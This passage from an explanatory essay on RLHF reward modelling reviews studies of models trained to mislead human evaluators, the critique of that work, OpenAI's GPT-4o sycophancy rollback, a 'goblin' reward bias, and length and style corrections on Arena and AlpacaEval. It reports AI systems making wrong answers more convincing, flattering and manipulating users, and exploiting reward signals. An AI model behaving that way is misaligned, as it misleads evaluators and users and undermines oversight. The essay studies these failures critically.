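| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the model was right. The last column covers only the problems that both versions got wrong. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model's accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

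Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for a rise in approval accompanied by more overestimates. An explicit likelihood model could allow for this by treating approval as weaker evidence, but its estimates of the evaluators' error rates would have to be updated as training proceeds. If half of all answers are correct, and evaluators approve 75% of the correct ones and 46.7% of the wrong ones, an approval raises the probability that an answer is correct from 50% to 62%. If they instead approve 70.2% of the wrong ones, an approval raises that probability only to 52%. A modeller who measured the error rates once, before training, would continue to treat approval as stronger evidence than it was.

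### Training without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how realistic this training was. They re-ran the experiment that used the reward from Arena votes and found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. They estimate that this made about 87% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score only how good an argument sounded. The trained policy picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

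Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They don't count the full-passage result as reward hacking, because accuracy no longer fell as the learned score rose. But the original study also found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same, so only new human judgements could show whether people would still be misled. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or re-run the other two experiments, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

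In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's group replied that truncation is common in popular training software and that people with limited time can't check long documents either. The second point is a fair description of much real annotation. In this study, though, the evaluators had the passage and the reward model didn't, so the failure comes at least partly from the reward model's input, and a posterior given the same input would share it. The human judgements remain good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the reward model's input includes the information needed to judge the answer.

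Paid evaluators can also give answers that don't reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators had leaned in a particular direction. For example, if six annotators call something harmful and four don't, removing three inconsistent annotators from the six flips the verdict to four against three.

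Giving inconsistent people a very low β has much the same effect as removing them. This is sensible if they were careless, but if they were inconsistent because they found the question hard, the modeller is deciding that their doubts shouldn't count.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Users who click thumbs-up may be rating replies about their own plans and opinions, so flattery has more opportunity to influence them than paid evaluators, who usually judge answers to other people's questions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were a small minority.

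On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines several reward signals in training, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

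OpenAI didn't publish the weights of these signals, but a made-up example shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the user signal scores it 1.5 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower overall, but with equal weights it scores 0.25 points higher. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 0.7% of the time with the first weights and 92% of the time with equal weights.

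OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the new version because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so a preference for agreeable answers would raise both the reward and the trial results. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its members overrate padding. The testers used a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something.

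OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with honesty or personality block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users and said it was revising how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. These changes affect which feedback counts and what can block a release, but they don't include an explicit model of why a user clicks thumbs-up.

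OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had released several changes together, so the rollback doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### A reward for goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to its source. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. The habit grew with later models, and by GPT-5.4 it was most common among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

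OpenAI then compared the model's answers to the same training tasks with and without words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. Creature metaphors were probably correlated with playful writing, which the reward was supposed to favour, so they look like a spurious feature.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Such examples can include a model's own outputs, so training on them can teach a model to imitate a habit that was previously rewarded. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by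 then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.

This is stronger evidence of cause than the GPT-4o accounts, because OpenAI measured what the reward favoured. But OpenAI didn't say whether the reward came from a network trained on human comparisons or from a language model applying written criteria, so the case may not involve a learned reward model in the strict sense.

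A term for creature words could have cancelled the bias, but nobody would have thought to include one before the goblins appeared. The spread of goblins to other personalities is a separate problem that arose during policy training, so it could also have happened with an explicit likelihood model whose reward favoured goblins in one setting.

### Style terms in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit to visitors' votes. In 2024 the group that ran it added terms for style, which it described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The model is

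P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g₁ · z₁ + g₂ · z₂ + g₃ · z₃ + g₄ · z₄)))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two language models. The four z's compare their answers' length, lists, headers and bold text, and the g's measure how much each difference sways voters. The fit estimates the strengths and the g's together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

LMSYS calculates each z by dividing the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then normalising the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference in length gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

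Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale wins 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the other three coefficients rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. The table shows how the ranks of four models changed depending on which terms LMSYS included.

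| Language model | No style terms | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The first, third and fourth models were tied before the correction and up to 14 places apart after it. Claude 3 Opus ranks 8th, 10th or 14th depending on which terms the modeller includes.

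The site later tried also controlling for emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick then dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a cheaper test in which a language model does the voting. It compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The judge favoured long answers, and developers could exploit this simply by asking their models for more detail. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled its choices as

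P(m over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_m − s_b + c · tanh(d) + (k_m − k_b) · h_x)))

where m is the chatbot under test and b the baseline. The difference in length, d, is in standard deviations, and the function tanh levels off at 1, so extra words matter less once an answer is already much longer. The number h_x describes the difficulty of instruction x, and k how strongly difficulty affects each model. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and averaged over the instructions. The result estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

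GPT-4 Turbo had originally won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With the correction for length, it won 41.9% and 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers.

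The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena is an imperfect standard because its voters also favour long answers, and the judge's bias toward length may simply have been stronger than theirs. *Style Outweighs Substance* raises a concern beyond length, reporting that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

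### Deciding what should count

A corrected ranking estimates how people would have voted on answers they never saw, such as answers of equal length. Whether this is the right comparison depends on why the longer answers won. Suppose chatbot A beats B 60% of the time, and its answers are typically one unit longer on Arena's normalised scale. Subtracting 0.249 from the log odds lowers its win rate to 54%. We can't tell from the votes whether the extra length was padding, which would make 54% the fairer figure, or detail that readers needed. LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and it hoped to run randomised trials.

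Tone raises the same difficulty. On Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me". A single coefficient for negativity can't distinguish these users from those who would prefer a polite answer.

Some biases are easier to call mistakes than others. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site found that voters in a new kind of comparison favoured the answer on the left. The site added a term to correct for this, and position plainly doesn't make an answer better. It also added a term for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. This is more debatable, because such a model might really continue the conversation better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time, although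 users may reasonably care about speed.

More votes can make the estimates of the style coefficients more precise, but deciding whether to subtract them requires a judgement about what the ranking is for. Arena has not settled on one approach. In August 2025 it returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default for search because style affected votes differently there. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

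### Leaderboards as targets

Developers try to raise their scores on these leaderboards. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the standard version did significantly worse, and cited a study that counted at least 27 versions Meta had tested privately. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest scorer would be expected to land about two standard errors above their average by chance. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed other figures in that study, including the share of open models on the site.

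A correction for answer length can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Every bad answer was then short, so the formula could attribute the losses to length. The altered system won 3.7% of comparisons before the correction and 25.9% after it. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. The penalty acts like a prior belief that a chatbot which loses is probably bad.

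These attempts try far fewer ways to exploit a score than policy training does, because they involve only a few dozen versions of a chatbot or one hand-made trick. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their correction could also be used in RLHF, but its success on a leaderboard doesn't show that it would work there. The length penalty that led to reward bias substitution is a reason to doubt that it would.

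The OpenAI cases do involve that kind of pressure, at the scale of a public product, but they have no comparison group, because no company has reported training the same deployed assistant once with an ordinary learned reward and once with an explicit model of its users. We therefore can't tell whether an explicit model would have treated the thumbs-up clicks of April 2025 as biased by a taste for flattery or as evidence that flattery was what people wanted.
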